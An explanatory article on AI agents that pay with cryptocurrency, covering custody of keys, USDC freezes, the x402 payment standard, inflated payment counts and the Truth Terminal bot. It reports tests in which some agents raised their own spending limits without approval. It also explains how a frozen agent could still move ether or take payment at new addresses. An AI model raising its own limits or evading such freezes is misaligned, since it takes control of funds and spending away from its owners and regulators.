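# Crypto wallets held by AI agents and the limits of stablecoin freezes

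## What does it mean for a program to hold cryptocurrency?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions without a person approving each step. Agents search the web, write and run code and send email, and some also pay for things. Some payments go through ordinary channels such as bank cards. Others use cryptocurrency, which is money that exists as entries on a public blockchain, and in particular stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of one US dollar. An agent with money can rent computers, buy data and hire people. If an agent malfunctioned, committed fraud or kept running after its operator wanted it shut down, someone would need to know whether its cryptocurrency could be blocked as a bank account can.

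A bank can block payments from an account because it keeps the only authoritative record of that account. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which use a common procedure to settle the order of new entries. The people who run these computers need not trust one another, and none of them can block an account alone. Whether anyone else can stop a payment depends on who can use the key that authorises it, and on whether the asset is the blockchain's own currency or a token that a company controls.

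### Keys, addresses and transfers

*Ethereum accounts*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website, describes how software creates an account on Ethereum, the blockchain that carries the most stablecoins by value. The software generates a private key, a random secret number of 64 hexadecimal characters, and computes a public key from it. It then takes the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key as the address, the public identifier at which the ledger records funds. Nobody can work back from an address to its private key. Creating an account of this kind costs nothing, so a program can create any number of them.

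The coins stay on the ledger, and the holder has the private key. A wallet is the software or service that keeps the key and signs with it. To pay someone, the wallet writes a message with the recipient, the amount, and a running count of the account's past transactions, then signs it with the key. Every computer on the network can use the signature to check that the signer had the right key, without seeing the key. The count stops a third party from rebroadcasting the signed message to collect twice.

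The sender of each transfer must also pay a network fee, which Ethereum accepts only in ether, its own currency. In an example from the same website's guide to *Gas and fees*, a plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units of computation. If the minimum price for the next block of transactions is 10 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and the sender adds a tip of 2 gwei per unit, the fee is 21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. The protocol destroys the minimum-price portion, and the tip goes to the validator who adds the block. Validators favour transactions with higher fees, so the fee works as a bid for a place in the next block. The sender still pays the fee if a transaction runs and then fails.

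Once a validator has put the transfer in a block and the network has settled on that block, nobody can reverse the payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts a private key with the access keys that programs normally use on the web. A weather service, for example, can limit or cancel an access key, whereas a private key is a "bearer asset", closer to a banknote. Whoever has the private key can spend the funds it controls, and nobody can revoke it.

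None of these steps requires the account holder to be identified. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of research on both technologies, lists the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that matter most for AI. A program lacks the name and legal existence that a bank requires of a customer, but it can produce the valid signature that the network requires. Being able to sign gives the program control of the money but not legal ownership, and a court might well decide that the funds belong to the person who set up the agent.

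Financial regulation has mostly left this gap open. As Allen and colleagues recount, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau decided in 2013 that businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency are money transmitters, but people who merely use it are not. The rules therefore apply mainly where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money or back. According to the survey, it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue if no human directs an agent's transactions.

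### Who can use the key

Talk of an agent "having a wallet" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in who can stop a payment.

Often a company holds the key to an agent's wallet and signs transfers when the agent requests them. If the agent instead has an account at an exchange, a business where people trade cryptocurrencies, the exchange pools its customers' coins at its own addresses and records each customer's balance in a database. Either way, the company can refuse a payment, cap the daily total or cancel the agent's access, and a court can order it to do so. *Mapping Stablecoin Supply* (Ahmed and Bhattacharya, 2026) points out that exchanges also identify their customers, so balances there can be traced and, if necessary, frozen.

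A company and a user can also split the key, using cryptographic methods that let them hold separate shares and sign jointly without the whole key ever being in one place. Algithami describes these schemes as a defence against theft, since a thief who steals one share gets nothing. The split also affects who can block a payment. If a signature needs both of two shares, the company and the user can each block it. If it needs two of three and the user holds two, the user can pay without the company. An outsider therefore needs to know how many shares a signature requires and who holds them to tell who controls the funds.

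The remaining arrangement is self-custody by a program instead of a person, in which the agent is meant to be the only one able to use the key. Payments then need no one else's approval, so no one can refuse them. Allen and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary online platform, whose operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent transaction. Usually, though, someone else can get the key. If it is a file on a rented server, the server's administrator can copy it and move the money first. The agent has sole use of the key only when the key is kept in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can hide it even from the machine's owner. Whoever runs the machine can still switch it off, which ends the payments and leaves the money stranded at its address.

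People can also build limits into self-custody with a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it. A contract can hold funds at its own address, which has no private key, so the contract's code controls what leaves it. An owner could put an agent's budget in a contract that lets the agent's key spend 20 dollars a day and lets the owner's key cancel the agent's. Allen and colleagues list such spending caps among the safeguards that suit blockchains, along with automatic cut-offs when an agent suddenly spends much faster than usual. These limits apply only to money in the contract, and don't cover money that an agent persuades someone to pay into a new address it has generated.

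The amount of money beyond the reach of any custodian is hard to measure. Ahmed and Bhattacharya traced stablecoins with conventional reserves and found $76 billion, nearly 30 percent of the supply, on exchanges. They could not attribute half of the supply to any known venue. Some of those addresses surely belong to companies not identified in the data, so half is not an estimate of self-custody, but it suggests that pressure on exchanges alone would miss much of the supply. Exchanges hold about 70 percent of the USDT on Ethereum but less than 5 percent of the USDT on Tron, a rival blockchain.

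### Native assets and issued tokens

Even when an agent holds its money without a custodian, a company may have issued that money. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a blockchain's native asset, such as ether or bitcoin, from the tokens that people create on that blockchain. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, and the protocol itself moves them. For ether, the software that every participating computer runs includes a rule that a valid signature moves ether from one address to another, but no rule that lets a company block the transfer.

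A token exists inside a smart contract that keeps a table of addresses and balances. Circle's *How the USDC Token Contract Works* explains that sending a token means calling the contract to update the sender's and recipient's balances. The contract makes the change if it meets the conditions its author set. An author can leave out every special power so that nobody can interfere later, but the companies behind the big dollar stablecoins included such powers in their contracts.

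Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, dominate the stablecoin market. Each promises that it backs its tokens with a reserve of conventional assets. According to The Block's *The Largest Stablecoins Ranked*, Tether's reserve consists of US Treasury bills, cash, short-term loans against securities and other liquid assets, and the company publishes a statement on it every quarter. The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law, lets only firms from the United States or from countries with comparable rules issue stablecoins for the American market. Tether, which is based in El Salvador, has launched a separate token for that market through an American bank. USDC complies with the act.

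Circle, which issues USDC, controls every administrative role in the token's contract, according to its documentation. It must be able to create tokens when dollars come in and destroy them when holders redeem, to keep the supply matched to the reserve. It limits how many tokens each entity that creates them can issue, which reduces the damage if a thief takes one over. It can pause the whole contract after a serious bug or the theft of an important key. Nobody can alter a contract's code on Ethereum after deployment, so to allow upgrades, the contract at USDC's permanent address passes each call to a second contract that Circle can replace. Circle can also freeze an address by adding it to a blacklist, which stops it from sending or receiving USDC.

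Most of these powers have technical purposes, but the blacklist exists for legal reasons. Wu and colleagues trace it to the fact that stablecoin issuers are identifiable legal entities, which the US Treasury's sanctions office can give orders to. Removing the blacklist would give customers less independence than it might seem, because a court could still reach the issuer's reserve, which is held in banks and government bonds. Some stablecoins are instead backed by cryptocurrency locked in smart contracts, but they are small by comparison.

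All stablecoins together were worth $283.62 billion on 27 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). USDT made up $173.55 billion (61 percent), USDC $69.14 billion (24 percent), and Dai, the best-known stablecoin backed by cryptocurrency, $4.52 billion. The market had shrunk from $303.0 billion at the end of 2025, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026), to $279.26 billion by 1 December 2026, according to Whale Alert's *Stablecoin supply falls 5.4% to $279.26B, signaling tighter crypto liquidity* (2026). Data providers count differently, so differences of a few billion dollars mean little. The concentration is more important here, because two companies issue about 86 percent of the market and each can freeze its own token.

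Agents tend to use stablecoins because, as Allen and colleagues note, a stablecoin gives an agent a predictable unit of account, while the prices of ether and other native assets fluctuate. A seller who charges two cents for a web request wants the payment to be worth two cents. Programs can pay for such requests through x402, an open standard whose payments are mostly in the stablecoin USDC.

### One address, two assets

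Suppose only an agent can use the key to an Ethereum address, and the ledger records 100 USDC and 0.01 ether at that address. The ether is worth about $17 at the late-November price of $1,682 that CoinLab lists. A wallet shows the two balances together, but the ledger stores the ether balance in the account's own record and the USDC balance in a table inside Circle's contract.

To buy something for 4 USDC, the agent signs a transaction addressed to Circle's contract, with the instruction to move 4 USDC to the seller. It pays the network fee out of the ether. The contract confirms that Circle has not paused it and that neither address is on the blacklist, then lowers the agent's line to 96 and raises the seller's by 4. (The agent could manage without ether. Circle's contract also accepts a signed authorisation that somebody else submits, and that other party then pays the fee.)

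Now Circle blacklists the address. The agent still has its key and can sign transactions, but the contract rejects any transfer of the remaining 96 USDC. If the agent sends the transaction anyway, the failed attempt costs it a little ether. Customers can no longer pay USDC to the address. According to its policy on blocking addresses, Circle cannot single out particular tokens, so if 5 of the 96 USDC came from a theft and the other 91 from honest work, all 96 are stuck.

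The agent can still send its ether to anyone, because Circle has no role in ether transfers. At the fee in the earlier example, 0.01 ether would cover 39 plain transfers. If a wallet company had held the key, it could have stopped both assets by declining to sign. Circle can freeze only the USDC, but it can do so no matter who holds the key. The freeze applies to the address rather than the agent, so the agent can generate another address at no cost and take payment in USDC there until Circle blacklists that one too. The 96 USDC stay at the old address.

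## How do AI agents pay and get paid on a blockchain, and how much?

A plain USDC transfer is an awkward way for a program to buy something from a website, because the program must first learn the price and the seller's address, and the seller must work out which payment belongs to which request. The x402 standard adds these steps to HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request web pages. It is named after HTTP's status code 402, "Payment Required". FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) recounts that the engineers who wrote the 1997 version of HTTP reserved the code for future use because no payment system of the time could handle small charges. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, put the code to use in May 2025. According to Coinbase's *x402 Foundation*, the company handed the standard to a new body under the Linux Foundation on 2 April 2026,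 and forty organisations joined that body at launch.

### A one-cent purchase, step by step

Suppose an agent wants market data that a website sells for one cent. It requests the data, and the website's server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. Under the *x402 Specification v2*, the terms include the blockchain, the token, the amount, the address to pay and a time limit. USDC divides each dollar into a million units, so the server lists a one-cent price in USDC as 10,000. The server can offer several combinations of token and blockchain, and the buyer picks one. Most x402 payments are made on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, with much lower fees.

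The agent's wallet now signs an authorisation for the transfer, which somebody else can submit. The format comes from EIP-3009, one of the Ethereum Improvement Proposals through which developers agree on common standards. The wallet fills in the paying and receiving addresses, the amount, the earliest and latest times the transfer can happen, and a random number that the token's contract will accept only once. In the specification's example, the authorisation is valid for 65 seconds. Signing happens on the wallet's own machine, so it costs nothing and requires no ether. The agent then repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.

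The server could check the authorisation and submit it to the blockchain itself, but it usually leaves both jobs to a facilitator. The facilitator first makes six checks:

1. The signature is valid.
2. The agent's address holds enough USDC.
3. The amount covers the price.
4. The time window is open.
5. The details match the server's terms.
6. A simulated run of the transfer succeeds.

The simulation should catch a frozen address. The agent would then get a refusal instead of its data, and the seller would not have done any unpaid work.

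If the checks succeed, the server prepares the data and tells the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract and pays the network fee in ether. The contract independently verifies the signature, the times and the random number, checks the blacklist as usual, and moves 10,000 units to the seller. The server then delivers the data with a receipt that identifies the transaction. According to Coinbase's *Facilitator*, the facilitator never holds the money. It also cannot change the amount or the recipient, because doing so would invalidate the agent's signature.

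Payments made this way cost little enough to make a one-cent sale worthwhile. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, 2026) sampled the network fees that facilitators paid on Base, and their two estimates were about a tenth and a quarter of a cent per payment. According to *CDP Facilitator*, Coinbase's service charges the seller nothing for the first 1,000 settlements each month and a tenth of a cent for each one after that, so the seller keeps at least nine tenths of a one-cent payment. FintecDaily points out that the card fee on a three-cent purchase could exceed the purchase price.

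Several parties could have stopped the agent from getting its data.

| Party | How it could refuse | What the refusal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet company, if the agent uses one | Declines to sign | Money that the agent holds elsewhere |
| Seller | Withholds the data | Other sellers |
| Facilitator | Declines to verify or submit the payment | Sellers who use another facilitator or none |
| Circle, as issuer | Blacklists the agent's address or the seller's | Other assets, and USDC at other addresses |
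| Coinbase, as operator of Base | Leaves the transaction out of the ledger | Other blockchains that the seller accepts |

Circle is the hardest of these to avoid, because its contract applies the blacklist to every USDC transfer, whoever submits it. Facilitators are easier to replace. Coinbase declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, but it acknowledges that anyone can run a facilitator, and EIP-3009 lets anyone submit a signed authorisation. However, the seller picks the facilitator, so an agent that Coinbase turns away has to look for sellers who use a different one, which for now rules out a good part of the market. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a security study by Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), found that three facilitators handled 71 percent of x402 volume in mid-May 2026, with Coinbase the largest at about a third.

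One company can also appear in several rows of the table. If an agent pays from a Coinbase wallet, the seller uses Coinbase's facilitator, and the payment takes place on Base, Coinbase can stop it at three points. A typical x402 purchase runs through a handful of identifiable American companies, even though x402 is an open standard with no owner.

### The agent as seller

An agent can also run the server. Suppose it summarises company filings and charges one cent per summary. According to Base's *Accepting payments*, the seller writes the price in dollars, as "$0.01", and the payment software converts it into USDC units. When a customer's program requests a summary, the agent's server replies with code 402 and the agent's address. The customer signs the payment, the facilitator checks and submits it, and the USDC contract adds 10,000 units to the agent's balance. Coinbase lets sellers receive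 the money at any address they control, including one in self-custody. The agent doesn't need a bank account or a contract with a card company. If it sells 10,000 summaries in a month, it takes in $100 and owes Coinbase's facilitator $9.

A selling agent is easier to find than a buying one. It includes its payment address in its reply to every unpaid request, so an investigator can learn the address by requesting a summary without paying. The agent also needs somebody to host its server and some way for customers to discover it. Coinbase runs the Bazaar, the main catalogue that programs use to find x402 services. Coinbase's facilitator also deals only with sellers who have signed up for an access key, which Coinbase can cancel. If it did, the agent could switch to another facilitator, or check and submit the payments itself, in which case it would need ether for the network fees.

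If Circle blacklists a selling agent's address, the agent has to put a new address in its replies, where it is as public as the old one. Whether the agent can keep getting paid depends on how quickly it and Circle each act, and on whether anyone is watching that particular agent.

### Wallets that companies run for agents

The agents in these examples sign with their own keys. Anyone who obtains a key can empty the account, so many developers would rather not give one to a language model. Coinbase and Circle both offer wallets that let an agent make payments without seeing a key.

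Coinbase launched its wallet for AI agents in February 2026. Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, describe it as non-custodial, and Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* lists a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent" among the features. But according to the same documentation, the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, which is consistent with self-custody only if custody means being able to take the money. Coinbase keeps the keys in a secure enclave on Amazon's servers, and according to Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, not even Coinbase sees an unencrypted key, so an employee should be unable to copy one and spend the funds.

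The agent still has to send each transfer through Coinbase's service. Before a transfer reaches the blockchain, Coinbase screens it against the US Treasury's sanctions lists and blocks it if it fails. Coinbase also blocks transfers that its software rates as high-risk. The owner can cap what the agent spends in a session or in a single transaction. The agent therefore lacks the kind of self-custody that would keep others from stopping its payments.

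Circle's Agent Wallets instead split the key into two shares. According to Circle, both are needed to sign a transaction, and the agent sees neither. The user can set daily or monthly spending limits and allow or block payments to particular addresses. Circle screens every transfer against sanctions lists, as Coinbase does. Circle emphasises that it cannot move the funds without the user's authorisation, but the user also needs Circle's participation to move them.

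Agent Wallets can also hold ether and other native assets. Circle can block those assets in these wallets too, which it could not do if it were only the stablecoin's issuer. A government that wanted to block everything in an Agent Wallet could therefore go to Circle alone.

The spending limits protect the owner only if the agent cannot change them. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which some agents could raise their own limits without a person's approval. The company's sanctions screening is a separate control that the owner doesn't set.

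x402 does not require an agent to use a wallet of this kind. The seller receives a valid signature either way and cannot directly tell whether a company helped make it. These controls therefore restrain only agents whose owners want to restrain them or chose the most convenient product. The second group may well be large, because the company wallets come with ready-made payment software and no network fees.

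### Sessions, batches and cards

In its basic form, x402 records every purchase on the blockchain. This is uneconomical when the price is as low as a hundredth of a cent, because even on Base the network fee would be at least ten times the price. Several companies have therefore built ways to make many purchases with few blockchain transactions.

Stripe, a payments company, and Tempo, which runs a blockchain for payments, launched the Machine Payments Protocol in mid-March 2026. Like x402, it builds on HTTP's code 402. Dune, a company that publishes blockchain data, describes two ways to use it on Tempo. A "charge" is a single payment, much like an x402 purchase. In a "session", the agent first locks up a sum on the blockchain, which also limits its spending. The two sides then keep a running count of what the agent uses, and the blockchain records only the opening, the settlement and the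 close. Early use was slight. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the first few weeks at roughly 115,000 transactions worth about $25,000, or 22 cents each.

x402 itself now has similar options. Circle collects signed authorisations from many buyers and settles the net amounts in bulk, and Coinbase's facilitator can combine thousands of payments into one transaction. The companies in the middle know about each purchase, but anyone who studies the public ledger finds one entry where there were thousands of sales.

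Some agents never use a blockchain. The Machine Payments Protocol has a version for payment cards, which Visa contributed, and OpenAI's wallet for agents, launched in November 2026, uses ordinary cards. A bank can block a card no matter what software uses it, so an agent that pays by card presents no new difficulty. A developer who only wants an agent to shop at ordinary stores has little reason to choose a blockchain.

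### Counting the payments

x402 purchases are hard to measure because the ledger doesn't label them. Otherwise they should be easier to measure than card payments, since anyone can read the ledger. The request and the 402 reply happen on the web, and the blockchain records only a USDC transfer that one party signed and another submitted. People use such transfers for many other purposes.

Ling and colleagues counted the transfers on Base that used a signed authorisation and came from one of 30 known facilitators. Over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, they found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 paying addresses to 116,781 receiving addresses. The average payment was 32 cents. When they counted every signed authorisation, not only those from the known facilitators, the value rose to $772 million. When they counted all the USDC that the submitting addresses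 sent during the period, for any purpose, it rose to $42.3 billion. Estimates of agent commerce on Base can therefore differ widely depending on which transfers they include.

The $44.1 million may also include fake payments, because x402 payments cost very little to fake. A person can create two addresses and pay one from the other as often as they like, keeping the money while the facilitator covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost the facilitators about $356,000 in fees. People also have a reason to fake payments, since public rankings list x402 services by number of payments and promoters of some crypto tokens cite the totals.

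To separate such payments from real purchases, the researchers checked whether the money ever reached somebody else. They could not use the usual signs of fake trading, such as accounts that act at regular intervals, around the clock and in identical amounts, because an honest agent that pays a fixed price for each request does all of this too. They traced where the paying addresses got their USDC and where the receiving addresses sent it. A shared source of funds proves little by itself, because a wallet company may fill all its customers' wallets from one account. The researchers therefore grouped addresses into clusters when the same unusual funder had supplied them, or when the addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. They then sorted each payment by where the money ended up.

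| Category | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal to a linked cluster | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| To an address outside the payer's cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

In nearly all the fictitious payments, an address paid itself. Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The remaining fictitious payments were in four clusters, which moved $779,489 among their own addresses and sent nothing to anyone else.

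The internal payments are harder to interpret. In the largest cluster, which belongs to a service called lnpay, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98 percent of the money sent there went back to the wallets' original funder. Ling and colleagues decline to call these payments fake, although they look like inflation of the count, because a little money left the cluster and a wallet company with real customers might use the blockchain as its internal ledger. They compare such payments to entries in a card processor's books, which are not sales.

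### How much is independent?

The upper bound on independent activity is $20,258,746, the total left after removing the fictitious payments. The lower bound is $187,861, which counts only payments to services in Coinbase's catalogue from payers with no traceable link to the service they paid.

The bounds are so far apart because nobody can tell from the ledger whether two sums were commerce. The first is the $7.4 million in internal payments, which counts as commerce if the clusters are wallet companies with customers, but not if the operators are paying themselves. The second is about $12.6 million sent to outside addresses that aren't in the catalogue. Some of these addresses probably belong to private services that never advertised, and others may be ordinary wallets. Only the sellers' server logs would show whether anyone delivered something in return for the money.

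Neither bound is completely firm. If a seller paid itself through a route that the clustering missed, it would count as independent, and even the $187,861 would be too high. But Coinbase's catalogue is only one place to find services, and those it omits could account for a good deal of genuine trade. The researchers also trained a statistical model on payers' behaviour, and it classed 88 percent of the paying addresses in the third category as resembling manufactured traffic. They treat this as a rough estimate because people labelled the training examples and may have mistaken legitimate automation for fraud.

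The catalogue gives a more concrete reason to doubt the higher figures. In June 2026 it contained 25,163 offers payable on Base, but two sellers had produced more than three quarters of them from templates, and the offers used only 811 payment addresses in total. Of these addresses, 624 had ever received an x402 payment. Their median lifetime revenue was $3.96, and 249 had earned $10 or more. When the researchers sent a request to each of the 910 servers behind the offers, about half returned a working demand for payment. The agent selling one-cent summaries would do far better than most of these sellers even if it took its whole lifetime, rather than a month, to find 10,000 customers.

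None of the categories shows whether a payer is an AI agent, since any script can use x402. Fictitious and internal payers were active at nearly the same rate day and night, while payers of the advertised services concentrated their purchases in certain hours. Programs can run at any hour, so this daily pattern suggests that people were starting many of these purchases, perhaps by giving an agent a task during working hours. If so, the most credible part of the market consists largely of software making purchases for its users, and agents that spend on their own account are at most a part of it.

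The number of paying addresses is also a poor guide to the number of agents. One operator can run hundreds of wallets, as lnpay did, and 73 percent of paying addresses were active on just one day. Only 14,581 addresses made payments in January 2026. An issuer trying to freeze agents as a group would have trouble identifying them from this data.

### Later and larger counts

Since June 2026, most figures have come from blockchain analysis companies, and the newspapers have used Chainalysis's. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported more than 138 million payments on Base, and *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) put the total at about 138.5 million by the end of September. That is only slightly more than the 136.7 million that Ling and colleagues had counted by 23 June, so the two totals are not evidence of growth. At the pace of the first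 half of 2026, about 145,500 payments a day, another 14 million would have been added by the end of September. Either Chainalysis uses a stricter rule for counting payments or activity fell sharply over the summer.

Chainalysis counted more than 165 million payments worth more than $50 million across all blockchains, according to FintecDaily. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* counts 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. The July study found another 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million on Solana, using a looser rule than it used on Base. Including them would bring its total to about $53 million. The payment counts differ by tens of millions, but all three sources put the total value that has passed through x402 since it began at roughly $50 million, including circular payments. Visa subtracted some circular payments in the spring of 2026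 and arrived at $15.0 million, which falls within the bounds above.

Some published figures are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted 18.3 million payments worth $2.6 billion on five blockchains in August 2026. Almost all of the value went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens from one blockchain to another, and Bitquery compares the agents' own spending to the price of a used car. Its total is high for the same reason as the $772 million total from counting every signed authorisation on Base. Slides for a 2026 open-source conference, OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), give a figure of 75.41 million payments in 30 days, which would fit the end of 2025 much better than the summer of 2026. In November 2025, there were 64.3 million payments on Base alone, over 40 percent of them made by the three wallets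 that paid themselves.

The peak did not last. On 1 January 2026 the dominant facilitator on Base began to charge for each settlement, and the daily count dropped by about 684,000, the largest sustained fall of the period. Some of the big clusters shut down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain all of the drop. Even so, a fee of a fraction of a cent would matter far more to someone making millions of payments to themselves than to someone who wanted the data.

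FintecDaily, citing Chainalysis data, reports that AI models are the largest category of purchases, followed by data and search services. A program might pay two cents for an answer from a model or eight cents for a piece of code. About 87 percent of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

These sums are tiny by stablecoin standards. The full $44.1 million that moved on Base in 280 days equals about 0.06 percent of the USDC in existence, and the upper bound on independent activity is about $72,000 a day. But the totals omit much of what agents could be doing with cryptocurrency. If an agent sends USDC directly to a person or trades one token for another, no facilitator is involved and the transaction isn't counted, so an agent could hold a fortune without appearing in the totals.

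## Did the Truth Terminal bot control its own money?

Truth Terminal, a chatbot, could not spend any of its money, because its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet. The crypto press hailed the bot in October 2024 as the first AI millionaire, and many people concluded that it was in charge of its own money. Its fortune came from gifts, which counts of x402 payments leave out. The bot's posts on the social network X prompted a venture capitalist to send it bitcoin, and strangers then sent it hundreds of kinds of token.

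### From a $50,000 grant to $43 million on paper

In early 2024, Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, connected two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, and let them talk to each other without end. In one conversation the models invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene picture used for pranks on the early web. Ayrey then trained another model on his own chats with Claude, hoping to make a copy of himself. *Slop World*, a 2025 profile of Ayrey in the newsletter Pirate Wires, says that a coding mistake filled the training data with remarks that Claude had refused to go along with, and that the copy was crude and attention-seeking. Ayrey gave it an account on X in the summer of 2024.

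Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of Truth Terminal's first followers. In July the bot posted that they were discussing whether Andreessen would buy and release it. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Andreessen then suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what the bot needed. It listed its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it lost the ability to earn.

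Andreessen agreed and asked for a bitcoin address. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the payment to 9 July. Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become…* gives the exact sum as 0.86643115 bitcoin and reports that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of it through a series of other wallets. Ettinger could not tell whether or how the bot interacted with the wallet.

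The bot had posted about launching a token, but an anonymous developer launched one first. Around 10 October 2024, the developer used Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain, to make Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), named after a phrase in the bot's posts. GOAT is a memecoin, a token whose price depends on a joke and the attention it gets. Its holders posted about it to the bot, the bot endorsed it, and the price jumped. On 12 October the bot published a Solana address. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that traders coaxed the bot into sharing the address and sent nearly two million GOAT to it.

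In mid-October the tokens at that address were worth just under $500,000. By 24 October they were worth roughly $9.4 million, according to Unchained, a crypto news site. Only $1.4 million of that was GOAT, and the rest was other memecoins that people had sent. In January 2025, according to CryptoRank, the bot had more than 500 kinds of token worth a total of $43 million. At GOAT's peak market value of $1.3 billion, the original gift would have been worth about $2.5 million, so most of the fortune came from other tokens that were little known outside this market.

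These figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, and nobody could have sold them all at that price. The $43 million therefore reflects excitement about the tokens more than money available to spend. One of the gifts, a memecoin called SCOOP, fell from more than $7 million to $4.4 million in one morning. CryptoRank warned that selling the donated tokens would effectively kill the projects behind them.

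Protos reports that Ayrey admitted neither he nor the bot created the GOAT token. A sceptic quoted by Ettinger pointed out that the bot's wallet had filled up with free memecoins, not with trading profits from Andreessen's $50,000 grant. In the popular version of the story, however, the bot launched GOAT with Andreessen's money. His own firm came close to this version in the notes to a podcast episode, *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), where it credited the grant with sparking the bot's ambition to launch a token, which "eventually" led to GOAT.

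### Who held the key and who chose the posts

In a statement on X, Ayrey wrote that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or a similar legal entity. He said he would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. He also disclosed that he owned 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him, and promised not to trade on what he knew about the bot. ChainCatcher reproduced the statement, and IQ.wiki dates it to 21 October 2024.

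Two days later the bot posted, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet." Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, asked whether its human creator fully controlled its existing wallet and offered to help set up one the bot would control. The bot replied by asking what species "Russell" was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and the price of a memecoin called RUSSELL rose. The bot's posts could therefore change the price of tokens other people held, but the tokens at its own address couldn't be moved until Ayrey signed a transaction. In mid-October he was still planning to add software that would let the bot see its balance.

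*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) presents Truth Terminal as the most famous example of AI agents that transact autonomously in cryptocurrency. But Truth Terminal only promoted a token, and a person made the transactions. The paper argues that autonomous agents are hard to stop unless someone else stores the keys to their wallets, and Truth Terminal falls under that exception.

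It is harder to say how much of the promotion was the bot's own work. Ayrey has always maintained that the bot wrote every post. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reports that in October 2024, X users took the bot's spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author. Ayrey answered that a model without the usual polishing imitates the chaos of ordinary text, including typing errors. His explanation is reasonable, and the misspellings are weak evidence either way.

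When Andreessen made his grant, Ayrey said that he filtered the bot's replies before posting them. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said that he selects among the branches the model's output could take and works towards the novel ones. He told Pirate Wires in 2025 that he did not let the bot tweet some things. But in October 2024 he said that he had deleted only two posts, both containing the goatse picture.

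A person who picks one draft out of several has a lot of influence over what gets published, even if he writes none of it. The model and Ayrey probably both contributed to the persuasion that brought in the money, the model by writing the jokes and Ayrey by helping to choose which ones to use. Protos goes further and treats the whole affair as a performance by two men, in which Andreessen knew he was giving his bitcoin to Ayrey.

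### The foundation

Ayrey did set up the legal entity, a foundation to hold the bot's wallet assets and intellectual property, which he announced in January 2025, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). The foundation could hire staff, make grants and buy equipment such as processors for running AI models. Pirate Wires adds that the bot could now enter into contracts "with the help of human custodians".

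People also made the first big sale. At the start of January, Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to manage the holdings without disrupting the market. They accepted an anonymous offer for part of the bot's Fartcoin, another memecoin that its posts had inspired, and completed the sale on 21 January. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the price. Some of the proceeds went toward buying more GOAT. It is debatable whether a private sale to an anonymous buyer met Ayrey's promise of transparent governance.

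The foundation replaced one keyholder with a small group, which was safer because the bot's funds no longer depended on one person's passwords. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that a man in Australia had hacked him, defrauded people and gambled the money away. The foundation did not give the bot the key, however. Ayrey described the foundation as a short-term solution on the way to making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. In conversations around that time, the bot repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money, but it could not transfer the money itself.

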